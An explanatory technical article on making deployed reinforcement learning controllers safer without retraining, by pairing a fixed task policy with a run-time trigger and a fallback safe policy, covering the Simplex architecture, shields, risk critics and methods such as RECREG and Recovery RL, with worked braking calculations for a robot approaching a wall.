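# Patching a deployed reinforcement learning policy by handing control to a safer one

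## What it means to patch a policy without retraining it

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment (usually a simulator at first), receives a numerical score for the results, and changes its behaviour until the score stops improving. Developers then stop the learning and deploy the agent to control a robot, a car or a valve. Some deployed agents turn out to be unsafe. Their operators can retrain them, or they can leave the agent unchanged and add a patch consisting of a monitor and a second, more cautious controller. The monitor checks every action before the machine carries it out, and the second controller takes over when an action fails the check.

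### States, actions, reward and cost

The standard mathematical description of the setting is the Markov decision process, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, use to organise their survey of the field. At each time step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r. For a wheeled robot the state might be its speed and its distance from the nearest wall, the action its acceleration over the next tenth of a second, and the reward its progress towards a goal. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training sets the network's weights. The aim of training is the highest expected sum of rewards,

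E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

That sum does not treat a crash as a different kind of failure from a slow journey. A developer can subtract points for crashes, but must then balance that penalty against the points for progress. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, point out that this balance is hard to set because the actions with the highest reward may also raise the risk. A constrained Markov decision process separates safety from reward by adding a second signal, the cost c(s,a), which is positive when the agent violates a safety constraint and zero otherwise. The policy should then collect as much reward as possible while keeping its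 expected total cost under a limit.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a process of this kind. Its simulated agents have to reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls, and an episode ends at the goal or at the first violation. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) uses a stricter form, which replaces the cost with a set of safe states. A run is safe only if every state in it belongs to the set, so this form rules out even the rare crashes that a limit on average cost allows.

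### The patched agent as a rule

Call the deployed policy the task policy, π_task. It pursues the goal, and its weights stay fixed. The safe policy, π_safe, exists to avoid harm and makes no attempt at the task. The trigger is a test that looks at the current state and at the action the task policy has just chosen, and returns 1 if that action is too dangerous to carry out. Write a_task and a_safe for the actions that the two policies choose in state s. The patched agent then follows this rule at every step:

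carry out a_task, if trigger(s, a_task) = 0;

carry out a_safe, if trigger(s, a_task) = 1.

In Shefin and colleagues' patch, the trigger fires when the risk critic Q_risk(s, a_task), a learned estimate of future cost, exceeds a threshold.

Control engineers call this arrangement run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines it more generally as a function that takes the state and the desired action and returns the action the machine will carry out. The function's first priority is to keep the system within its constraints. Where the constraints leave any freedom, it stays as close as possible to the desired action. The rule above is the crudest function of this type, since it either passes the desired action through unchanged or discards it.

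The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a module that rejects or modifies unsafe actions before they reach the environment, and a recovery policy as one that takes over when the ordinary policy is likely to enter an unsafe state. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) uses "patching" differently, to mean local changes to a learned reward function. These changes do not check the agent's individual actions at run time.

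### Reasons to patch

The most obvious reason to avoid retraining is time. Majd and colleagues trained a simulated hospital robot with two established methods of reinforcement learning under safety constraints. After three hours of simulation, the robot was already safe at least 97% of the time, but it reached its goal on only 72 to 78% of its trips. Bringing that share above 90% took between 18 and 30 hours. These figures come from one simulated building. A simulator can run unattended, but their other test case was a powered lower-leg prosthesis, which a person would have to wear during each further round of trial and error.

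Retraining also has to be repeated, because the demands on a deployed machine keep changing. *Certify, Then Select* (2026) gives the examples of a person reaching across a robot's table and a shelf mounted above its workspace. Neither was in the robot's training data, and retraining for each would be impractical.

Some operators cannot retrain a policy. A company that bought its controller from a supplier, for example, may never see the weights. A patch can be built without them, as Shefin and colleagues do when they train their critics for a fixed policy without access to its internal structure. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the supervised controller can be anything, including a human. They open with the case of a student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less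 than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, then less than two years in service on those jets, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Retraining can also break behaviour that worked. A neural network uses the same weights for everything it does, so an update meant to improve one behaviour can disturb others. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) tested this by adapting agents to new tasks in small grid worlds, including a frozen lake where the agent has to avoid holes in the ice. Methods that only discouraged large changes to the weights could lose the safe behaviour learned on the old task, because a strong enough reward on the new task outweighed the penalty. These environments are much simpler than a factory, but the mechanism does not depend on their size.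 A separate safety mechanism avoids this problem and can also reduce verification work. Hobbs and colleagues note that once engineers have verified the monitor and the backup, they need not do so again each time somebody changes the main controller.

### What still needs training

"Without retraining" refers only to the task policy. Shefin and colleagues had to fit their risk critic to recorded transitions, and they took their safe policy from earlier researchers, who had trained it against an adversary. They also recommend using a sensitivity test to choose the threshold for each environment. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) describes a robot that runs on a frozen vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The system adds a monitor that detects when the robot has stalled and a learned corrector that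 tries to free it. To train the corrector, the researchers had a teacher with privileged information attempt 175 rescues, then kept the 87 that passed a counterfactual test.

Patching often involves some training, but an engineer can write the safe policy by hand when the safe action is obvious, as it is for a vehicle that only has to brake. Even then, the check has to run while the machine is working. Malomgré and Simoens consider that sensible for a fixed rule that takes little computation, but much less so when the judgment needs a simulator, a learned verifier or a human reviewer. Computation at every step may offset part of what the operator saves on training.

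### How patching differs from repair and from safe training

Several other methods aim at the same result by changing the weights.

- In counterexample-guided repair, Boetius and Leue search for starting states from which the policy ends up somewhere unsafe, change the weights to remove those failures, and search again.
- SARP, the method of Majd and colleagues, adjusts the weights offline against a model that predicts collisions, while holding the policy's actions close to the original ones.
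- Training under safety constraints builds the cost limit into the learning itself, so that the policy should come out safe for the task on which it trained.
- SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, calculates a region of weight settings that all provably give safe actions on the old task, and pulls every later update back into that region.

A successful repair makes the policy itself safer, whereas a patch leaves the task policy as dangerous as before, so an operator who switches off the trigger gets the old agent back. Anisimov and colleagues object to shields on similar grounds, because a shield has to keep running and may mask the loss of safe behaviour in the policy underneath. The objection is fair for patching too. It matters most when the operator plans to keep updating the task policy, because the only sign that the policy has become less safe may be that the trigger fires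 more often.

### Origin in the Simplex architecture

Engineers developed this scheme before deep learning, to safely upgrade feedback control and radar systems while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes plants that kept outdated controllers because people were afraid to change them. In one case, a line manager turned down a process with better yield and quality because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production completely. The usual safeguard, having several computers vote on each output, didn't help, because the old computers outvote the new ones if engineers upgrade only a minority, and a bug in the new code makes the system fail if they upgrade the majority.

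In their answer, the Simplex architecture, a complex new controller runs the plant. A simple, trusted controller, the safety unit, sits between the new controller and the rest of the system and can keep the new one in a safe condition. They divided the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (those that bring damage or injury) and hazardous states, which serve as a buffer between the two. They demonstrated the architecture on an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must keep upright, and invited the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the software while it ran. They reported that control could improve but not get worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues then applied the architecture to a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998).

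Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts the list, and a short test checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

Control is harder, because it may be impossible to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha therefore tests the state that the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still stabilise the system from there, the system accepts the command; otherwise it rejects it. He gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its backup uses the 747's control laws, which had more than 25 years of service. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range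 of conditions that the backup can handle.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) applies the Simplex design to neural controllers. Its advanced controller corresponds to the task policy, its baseline controller to the safe policy, and its decision module to the trigger. In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over.

That traditional version assumes that engineers have proved the baseline controller correct in advance, that they have a model of the plant from which to calculate where that controller can still recover, and that the sensors report the complete state. In reinforcement learning, often none of these assumptions holds. The safe policy may itself be a neural network that its developers have tested but not proved correct. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) gave up the advance proof for baseline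 controllers and relied on verification at run time. Where no model exists, developers replace the calculated boundary with a risk critic fitted to recorded experience. The agent may also receive only camera images or partial readings of the state.

A safety guarantee holds only while its assumptions do. Hobbs and colleagues call a safety mechanism assured when its output is always verifiably safe, whatever the main controller does, but they warn that this assurance fails if the real system differs significantly from the model. A patch with learned parts instead has a measured failure rate, which applies only under the test conditions.

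### A robot and a wall

A small calculation shows what the trigger has to do. The wheeled robot drives at 2 m/s straight towards a wall and cannot steer away. It can brake at 1 m/s², and it chooses a new action every 0.1 s. Its distance sensor is exact and its brakes act at once. The task policy always holds the speed, and the safe policy brakes as hard as it can. The cost is 1 if the robot hits the wall and 0 otherwise.

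For a rover near an obstacle, *Neural Simplex Architecture* uses the ordinary braking formula, the square of the speed divided by twice the maximum deceleration. Here that gives

2² / (2 × 1) = 2 m.

However, the robot can change its action only once every 0.1 s. If the trigger lets the task policy's action through, the robot covers another 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m before it can brake. The trigger may therefore pass the action only while the wall is at least 2.2 m away. From 2.2 m, one more step at full speed brings the robot to 2.0 m, and full braking then stops it exactly at the wall after two seconds, or 20 decisions. From 2.1 m, the same step brings it to 1.9 m, and even with full braking it hits the wall at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 1.9), or about 0.45 m/s.

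A state is recoverable if the safe policy can still avoid a violation from it. At 2 m/s, the robot can recover only if it is at least 2 m from the wall. At 1.9 m it can't, even though it has touched nothing and its cost so far is zero. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer be saved. A trigger that waited for the cost signal would fire only on impact. The trigger must also account for speed as well as distance, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 1 m/s, the robot needs only 0.5 m to stop, plus 0.1 m for the step of delay.

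## Deciding when to take control from the task policy

In the robot and wall example, one formula determined when to take control. At 2 m/s, the task policy may hold its speed only while the wall is at least 2.2 m away. Few deployed agents have such a formula, so their developers have to find the boundary another way. They can compute it in advance from a model of the environment, simulate a rescue at every step, or train a risk critic on recorded experience. A critic needs the least prior knowledge of the environment but gives the weakest guarantees.

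### Computing a shield in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced the first of these methods to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) explain in *RECREG* that a classical shield starts from a formal statement of safety and a "safety abstraction", a model that contains just enough of the environment's behaviour to judge whether an action is safe. An algorithm then computes which actions in each state of the model leave the agent a way to avoid a violation.

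The algorithm works backwards from failures, first marking every state in which the robot has hit the wall. It then marks every state in which all available actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. At 0.1 m/s, the robot needs one step of full braking to stop and covers 0.005 m, so the algorithm marks any state at that speed in which the wall is less than 0.005 m away. At 0.2 m/s, the robot needs two steps and 0.02 m. After 20 passes, the boundary for 2 m/s is 2 m, which matches the braking formula. The shield allows an action only if it leads to unmarked states, so the robot may hold 2 m/s when it is at least 2.2 m from the wall.

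The model has to include the environment's worst case. If the floor's grip is unknown and braking might be as weak as 0.5 m/s², the shield must assume 0.5 m/s² and trigger at 4.2 m. For this reason, Goodall and Belardinelli consider classical shields practical only for known environments or simple safety rules. Probabilistic shields are less strict, since they accept actions with a small enough chance of a violation, but their developers still have to supply the probability of every transition.

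*Safe Reinforcement Learning In Black-Box Environments Via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pre-shielding, which restricts the agent to a safe subset of actions before it chooses, from post-shielding, which checks the chosen action and corrects it if necessary. Pre-shielding leaves more of the decision to the agent. If an agent scores five possible moves and the shield removes the highest-scoring one, the agent can still take the second. But the agent must be able to choose from a restricted set. A network that outputs a single acceleration can't, and an operator without access to its internals can't change that. Post-shielding needs only the chosen action, so it is the natural form for a patch. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani) uses post-shielding, and only once the agent is running.

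Some safety rules depend on the past as well as the present. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, Goodall and Belardinelli test a rule that the submarine must return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single frame of the game doesn't show how long ago the diver came aboard, so a trigger needs some form of memory to enforce the rule. In small environments, Goodall and Belardinelli use an automaton to track the relevant history and treat its current state as part of the agent's state. For Seaquest, they instead use a recurrent neural network that summarises the game so far and learns to predict violations from that summary.

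### Simulating the rescue

Osbert Bastani's model predictive shielding avoids computing the whole boundary in advance. It checks only the action at hand:

1. Simulate the task policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the safe policy until it reaches a state in which it can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill.
3. If the simulated run contains no violation, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, let the safe policy act.

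When the wall is 2.3 m away, the simulated robot moves to 2.1 m from it, brakes, and stops 0.1 m short, so the action passes the check. At the next check, the simulated robot starts 2.1 m away and hits the wall, so the real robot brakes immediately and stops in time.

This works because, whenever the trigger rejects an action, the previous check has already simulated a recovery from the agent's current state. It requires a recoverable starting state, an accurate simulator, and a safe policy that can bring the agent somewhere it can stay. According to Rahman and colleagues, the safe policy in Bastani's version is a planner that returns the agent to a fixed safe point.

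The simulation must also run long enough to reveal a crash that can no longer be avoided. From 1.9 m, where the robot can no longer stop in time, one second of full braking leaves it 0.4 m from the wall and still moving at 1 m/s. If the simulation ended there, it would show no collision, and the trigger would wrongly accept the starting state as safe. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the danger of any action above the permitted risk will show up within some finite number of steps. Their examples are a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance and a submarine that fails to surface before its oxygen runs out. In practice, they suggest lengthening the simulation until the agent meets its safety target.

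If the environment is random, one simulation per action is not enough. The standard bound that Goodall and Belardinelli use requires 738 runs to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and about 26,500 to estimate it to within 1 point at 99% confidence. The robot has to finish these runs within the tenth of a second it has for each decision.

### Learning the risk from experience

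Where developers have no model to simulate, they can fit a risk critic to recorded experience. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, give the equation in full. Let c_t be 1 if the state s_t violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and let every episode end at its first violation. For each recorded transition from s_t to s_{t+1}, the critic's target is

y_t = c_t + (1 − c_t) · γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) ],

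where γ_risk is a discount factor for risk, separate from the one for reward, and the expectation runs over the next action a_{t+1}. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error ½ (Q_risk(s_t, a_t) − y_t)².

The critic's target is 1 at a crash. At every other step, it is γ_risk times the critic's own estimate for the next step, so over many updates the estimates also rise for the states that led to the crash. With γ_risk = 0.8, the estimate for a certain crash is 0.8 one step before it, 0.64 two steps before and 0.51 three steps before. With γ_risk = 1, the critic estimates the probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint.

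Shefin and colleagues define their critic with both a cost and a discount, but the loss they print omits both, so it only compares the critic's estimate with its own estimate for the next step. A critic that gave every state the same value, including crashes, would have zero loss. The omission is probably a mistake in the printed formula, since their text refers back to the correct definition. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the loss with both terms.

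The critic takes both the state and the proposed action as inputs so that it can catch an unsafe action before the robot takes it. At 2.1 m from the wall the robot can still stop, so a critic that judged only states would let the task policy continue, and one step later the robot would be at 1.9 m, too close to stop. Thananjeyan and colleagues make the same point about their own method, noting that a critic of states alone can't intervene until the agent has reached an unsafe state.

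Training a critic also requires examples of failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered their simulated navigation agents into the nearest obstacle to produce them. For a task where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, they recorded 20,000 steps, of which 363 were violations. Their method still did well on that task with 1,000 recorded steps, but markedly worse with fewer.

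Recordings like these contain far more failures than normal operation would. Luo and colleagues note that a critic trained on them starts out pessimistic. They welcome this because their critic keeps learning and becomes less pessimistic with use. If an operator freezes the critic when installing the patch, the critic stays pessimistic and raises false alarms.

Bethell and colleagues don't use a cost signal. They let the agent run unprotected for a number of episodes and train a classifier to separate safe actions from unsafe ones. They label an action unsafe only if the next state ends the episode in failure. For the robot, that would be the action taken in the last 0.2 m. Holding speed at 2.1 m, the action that makes the crash unavoidable, would count as inconclusive. To protect a machine with momentum, the classifier would have to recognise unsafe actions well before the ones labelled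 unsafe in its training data.

### Whose future the critic predicts

The target equation doesn't specify which policy supplies the next action a_{t+1}. Published methods differ on this, and the risk of an action depends heavily on which policy acts afterwards. The table shows the correct risk for each choice when the robot is moving at 2 m/s and the task policy proposes to hold that speed, with γ_risk = 1.

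| Who acts after the proposed action | Method | Risk at 10 m | Risk at 2.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | Shefin and colleagues | 1 | 1 |
| Patched agent | Thananjeyan and colleagues | 0, if the trigger fires in time later | 1 |
| Adversary trying to crash | Rahman and colleagues | 1 | 1 |
| Safe policy | Goodall and Belardinelli | 0 | 1 |

This robot's task policy never brakes, so it will hit the wall from any distance. Without discounting, a critic that predicts crashes under this policy outputs 1 at 10 m, and the trigger fires 8 m earlier than necessary. Discounting makes distant crashes count for less, but it can also make the trigger fire too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ_risk = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3 for one of their navigation tasks. With those settings, the critic's output for an inevitable crash exceeds the threshold only when the crash is at most five steps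 away, because 0.8⁵ is 0.33 and 0.8⁶ is 0.26. The robot travels 1 m in five steps, and if it starts braking 1 m from the wall, it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s.

Raising γ_risk to 0.9 would make the trigger fire 11 steps before a crash. At 2 m/s, that is 2.2 m away, which leaves enough room to brake. At 4 m/s, 11 steps cover 4.4 m, but the robot needs 8.4 m to brake. No single setting is right at every speed, because the discounted critic measures the time left before a crash, while braking distance grows with the square of speed.

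The trigger can also fire too late. For example, a better task policy might always brake hard at the last moment, while the safe policy brakes at only 0.5 m/s² to protect a fragile load. At 3 m, the critic outputs 0 because the task policy would stop in time, but the safe policy would need 4 m. If an attacker now interferes with the task policy, the trigger will fire when the safe policy can no longer stop in time.

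Thananjeyan and colleagues' critic predicts what will actually happen to the patched agent, with both policies in use. But that prediction depends on the trigger. Suppose an early version of the trigger missed 30% of walls, and the critic learned from those runs. At 10 m from a wall, the critic outputs 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, the trigger now fires there, although braking from 10 m would certainly succeed. The recorded runs therefore no longer describe how the patched agent behaves.

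Goodall and Belardinelli criticise Recovery RL on these grounds, arguing that it may confine the task policy to a smaller region than safety requires. Thananjeyan and colleagues keep updating the critic and the safe policy as the agent runs, which partly addresses the objection. In their block-lifting task, switching off those updates hurt performance much less than skipping the initial training on recorded failures.

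**An adversary.** Rahman and colleagues train a policy to cause as many violations as it can, and use that policy's critic as their trigger. The critic's estimates don't depend on the task policy, so they remain valid when somebody tampers with it. But they measure how quickly an adversary could cause a crash. Take two robots that can accelerate at 1 m/s². One is 1.9 m from a wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, and the other is standing still 0.31 m from the wall. An adversary could crash either of them in about 0.8 seconds, so the discounted critic gives both the same value. No threshold on that value can separate the first robot, which can't stop in time, from the second, which is in no danger as long as its brakes stay on.

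A critic for the safe policy estimates the chance that the policy would fail to keep the system safe if it took control immediately after the proposed action. For the robot, this estimate is 0 until holding speed would carry the robot past the last point at which braking works, and 1 from then on. The critic needs no discount to ignore distant walls. Model predictive shielding computes the same quantity by simulation.

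The estimate applies to only one safe policy. With the gentler brakes, the boundary moves from 2.2 m to 4.2 m, so a developer who replaces the safe policy must also refit the critic. This trigger also lets the task policy go right up to the boundary, where a small error in the estimate is enough to cause a crash.

### RECREG

Goodall and Belardinelli build their method on this last estimate. At step t, the trigger allows the task policy's action if the probability of a violation, assuming the safe policy acts from then on, is below a limit ε_t. The limits must add up to at most ε, the risk the operator accepts for the whole run. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the run then violates the safety rule with probability at most ε.

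In the proof, only the safe policy acts after the task policy's last action, and the check has limited the remaining risk to ε_t. Each action that the trigger accepted earlier adds at most its own limit to the total. The printed sum omits the case in which the safe policy has to act before the trigger has accepted any action. If the starting state carries a risk close to ε even under the safe policy, adding that risk could bring the total close to 2ε. The guarantee is therefore most convincing when the starting state carries almost no risk.

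The theorem is useful for patching because it holds for any task policy, including one that an attacker controls, provided that the check comes after the attack. It also doesn't require the best possible safe policy, only one that is good enough from the starting states. A better safe policy makes the trigger more permissive.

Knowing the probability is the hard part. In the method's exact mode, the developer supplies the true dynamics, while in the model-based mode, the agent estimates them by counting transitions. The model-based guarantee requires the agent to visit every state-action pair a number of times that grows with (H/ε′)², where H is the number of steps the check looks ahead and ε′ is the tolerated error. For H = 20 and ε′ = 0.01, that term alone is four million, and the bound multiplies it by the number of states. The model-free mode trains a critic directly, with the safe policy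 choosing the next action and no discount over a fixed horizon. Its guarantee applies only once the critic has converged.

The experiments in small environments mostly match the theory. Goodall and Belardinelli used the true dynamics to compare their method, RECREG, with ProbShield, an earlier probabilistic shield. In a miniature Pac-Man with a required safety of 99%, RECREG reached 99.7% and ProbShield 99.3%, with average returns of 0.995 and 0.966. In a grid world with the same requirement, the gap in return was wider, with 26.3 for RECREG and 19.0 for ProbShield. RECREG missed one target, reaching 95.1% in a media-streaming task that required 96%, but the shortfall was within the reported margin of 0.9 points. When the agent had to learn the risk for itself, it fell short mainly in environments with many states.

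They also tried the method on Seaquest, using a learned model of the game. RECREG scored higher than the two other safe methods and kept violations low. For one of the two safety rules, this is weak evidence, because the rule largely described good play and even an agent without any safety mechanism rarely broke it. All of these experiments trained the task policy and the safe policy together, so they did not test a patch around a fixed policy, which the theorem does cover.

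### Choosing the threshold

Most developers set the threshold by trial. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned it together with γ_risk for each task, looking for the best ratio of successes to violations, and chose thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35. A threshold can only be interpreted together with its discount, γ_risk. For a maze, they used a threshold of 0.15 and a γ_risk of 0.5, so the trigger doesn't fire, even for a certain crash, until the crash is two steps away. The 0.15 is therefore not a 15% chance of hitting a wall. Once they had fixed γ_risk, violations stayed fairly low over a range of thresholds, at least in the block-lifting task. Rahman and colleagues also choose a threshold for each environment, using a sensitivity test.

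This kind of tuning requires watching the agent fail, so it has to be done in a simulator or under supervision. Goodall and Belardinelli instead start from the risk that the operator will accept and divide it among the steps. A 1% risk spread evenly over 1,000 steps allows each step a failure probability of only 0.00001. To be 99% confident that a rescue from a given state fails no more often than that, a developer would need about 460,000 simulated rescues without a failure.

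Goodall and Belardinelli themselves consider the even split too conservative. They prefer to keep a running budget and deduct only each step's immediate risk, because deducting the whole future risk at every step would count the same danger repeatedly. They also allow tuning ε_t freely, but that gives up the guarantee.

Bethell and colleagues use a shield that adjusts its own threshold, becoming more or less cautious according to the agent's recent safety record. That suits an agent that is still exploring. On a deployed machine, a long period without incidents may only mean that no hazard has come up, and making the shield less cautious then would be a mistake.

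### False alarms and missed alarms

Danger is rare in normal operation, so even an accurate trigger fires mostly when it needn't. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 steps are dangerous, and that the trigger detects 95% of dangerous steps and gives a false alarm on 2% of the others. It will then order

0.95 × 100 = 95 necessary handovers and

0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 unnecessary ones.

Only about one handover in 22 is needed. The false alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 0.1% for half of the handovers to be needed.

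For the robot, 100,000 steps are a little under three hours of driving, with a false alarm about every five seconds. Each false alarm slows the robot by 0.1 m/s. Because the task policy only maintains the robot's current speed, 20 false alarms would stop the robot in under two minutes. Raising the threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but the trigger would then miss more dangerous steps than the 5 it misses now.

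These rates are per step, but an operator cares about accidents. Dangerous steps usually come in runs, as when a robot approaches a wall, so a trigger that misses one step may catch the next. The later alarm helps only if the robot still has enough room to avoid the wall. If the trigger misses the step at 2.1 m, the alarm at 1.9 m comes too late to prevent the collision.

After an accident, it matters whether the trigger or the safe policy failed. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded which policy was in control at each violation. The safe policy had already taken over in 83 to 86% of violations in the maze and 95 to 98% in the basic block-lifting task. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it had never taken over, so the critic had failed to detect the danger every time. The high percentages in simulation don't show that the trigger worked, because they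 include cases in which it fired too late for the safe policy to help.

A late alarm can come from a perfectly correct rule with bad input. Suppose that the robot's distance sensor reads 0.5 m too high. At a reading of 2.2 m the trigger lets the robot continue, although the wall is really 1.7 m away. One step later the reading is 2.0 m, the trigger fires, and the safe policy brakes as hard as it can from a true distance of 1.5 m. The robot hits the wall at

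√(2² − 2 × 1 × 1.5) = 1 m/s.

A quarter-second delay between sensing and braking would have the same effect, because the robot covers 0.5 m in that time. The patch has still halved the impact speed, but a cost signal of 0 or 1 records it as a complete failure.

If the engineer knows that the sensor can be wrong by at most 0.5 m, they can have the safer policy take control at 2.7 m instead of 2.2 m, and accept that the robot will sometimes stop half a metre early. A learned critic has no such known limit on its error. Its developers can measure its error on the states in their test data, but they have to use judgment to choose the margin for all other states.

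## Building the safe policy that takes over

Once the trigger fires, the safe policy has to keep the agent out of danger, wherever the agent is. For the robot and the wall, full braking is enough because the robot is safe once it stops. When developers don't know such a simple rule, they have to either let the agent plan an escape with a model of its environment or train a second policy to avoid harm.

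### Fixed manoeuvres

A fixed manoeuvre is a response an engineer writes in advance, such as the F-16 rolling to wings level and then pulling up. It needs no training data, and for a simple machine the engineer can calculate exactly where it works, as with the robot's 2 m stopping distance. The trigger for the manoeuvre can be learned. Thananjeyan and colleagues cite a navigation system by Richter and Roy that learns the probability of a collision and uses it to activate a hand-designed safety controller.

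The manoeuvre has to end in a state where the agent can safely stay, and standing still isn't always safe. A walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over. In one of Thananjeyan and colleagues' simulated tasks, a gripper has to lift a block while a second arm moves in and out of the workspace, and that arm can hit the gripper if it stops.

Where stopping is safe, developers should check that a trained policy does better than stopping. The simulated agents that Shefin and colleagues patched are points that move around a plane. Luo and colleagues, who use two of the same navigation tasks, compute each new position as a linear function of the old position and the action, plus random noise. If the old position carries over unchanged, an agent that chooses an action of zero stays where it is, apart from the noise, so a one-line policy that always chooses zero is safe. Rahman and colleagues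 compared their trained safe policy with seven other methods on such tasks, but none was a fixed manoeuvre such as stopping, so their results can't show how much training improves on stopping.

### Planning an escape

A planner works out a new manoeuvre for each situation. In model predictive control, it simulates many possible action sequences, carries out only the first action of the best one, and then plans again from the new state.

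The planner needs a model and something to aim for. In Bastani's version, the aim is a fixed safe point, which may be a long way off. Thananjeyan and colleagues consider a full reset of this kind impractical or inefficient in many settings, and send the agent to nearby safe states instead. Their planner looks for the sequence with the lowest total risk,

Q_risk(ŝ_t, a_t) + Q_risk(ŝ_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + Q_risk(ŝ_{t+H}, a_{t+H}),

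where H is the number of steps it looks ahead and each ŝ is a state that the model predicts. The model itself is a set of five neural networks fitted to recorded experience. The planner tries 400 sequences, keeps the 40 with the lowest risk, generates new ones similar to those, and does this for five rounds. That comes to about 2,000 simulated sequences for every decision.

In the block-lifting tasks, planning worked much better than the trained recovery policy described below, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that errors in the risk critic affect the planner less. But the planner's model adds errors of its own. If the model predicts that the robot can brake at 1 m/s², but its worn brakes slow it at only 0.8 m/s², the robot will need 2.5 m to make a stop planned for 2 m.

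### Training a policy to reduce the risk

*Recovery RL* also has a version without a model, in which a neural network, the recovery policy, learns to choose the action that the risk critic rates lowest. Luo and colleagues write its training loss as

L = Q_risk(s, π_rec(s)).

For each recorded state, the recovery policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. Training calculates how a slight change in the action would change that estimate, then adjusts the recovery policy's weights to lower the estimate. The critic's weights stay fixed during this step. Thananjeyan and colleagues first train both networks for 10,000 steps on the recorded failures. Their recovery policy always gives the same action for a given state because they did not want it to explore widely.

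The discount γ_risk makes the trigger's threshold hard to set, but it also teaches the recovery policy to delay a crash it can't prevent. At 2 m/s and 1.9 m from the wall, the robot will crash whatever it does. It crashes in about 10 steps if it holds its speed and in about 16 if it brakes fully. With γ_risk = 0.8, the risks are about 0.11 and 0.03, so the recovery policy learns to brake and the robot hits the wall more slowly. With γ_risk = 1, both risks are 1, so training doesn't favor braking.

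A weakness of this design is that the trigger and the safe policy share a critic. Suppose the recordings contain no sharp swerves and the critic wrongly rates a swerve as harmless. The trigger will then let the task policy swerve. If the trigger fires for some other reason, the recovery policy may also choose to swerve, because it looks for the action with the lowest estimate. Shefin and colleagues' patch is less exposed to this problem because its trigger uses a critic fitted to the task policy and its safe policy comes from a separate training process.

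*Recovery RL* was also designed for a task policy that keeps learning. Whenever the recovery policy steps in, the software records the result as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it, so the task policy learns that driving at an obstacle makes no progress. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task. A patch can't benefit from relabelling because its task policy is frozen. That policy will make the same dangerous proposal every time the agent returns to the same state, so the success rates in the original paper may not carry over to a patch that uses the same recovery policy.

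### Learning safety from an adversary

The safe policy in Shefin and colleagues' main patch comes from Adversarial Behavior Exclusion (AdvEx-RL), the method of Rahman and colleagues. The method uses a policy that has learned to cause failures, rather than recordings of failures.

In the first stage, they train an adversary, π_adv, to maximise

E[ c(s,a) + α H(π_adv(·|s)) ].

The first term is the cost, so the adversary learns to crash. H is the entropy of its choices, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. α sets the weight of this entropy bonus, which encourages the adversary to try different ways of crashing. Training also produces the critic Q_adv, which both their trigger and the next stage use.

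In the second stage, they train the safe policy to behave as differently from the adversary as possible. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two policies P and Q in a given state, it is

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) ),

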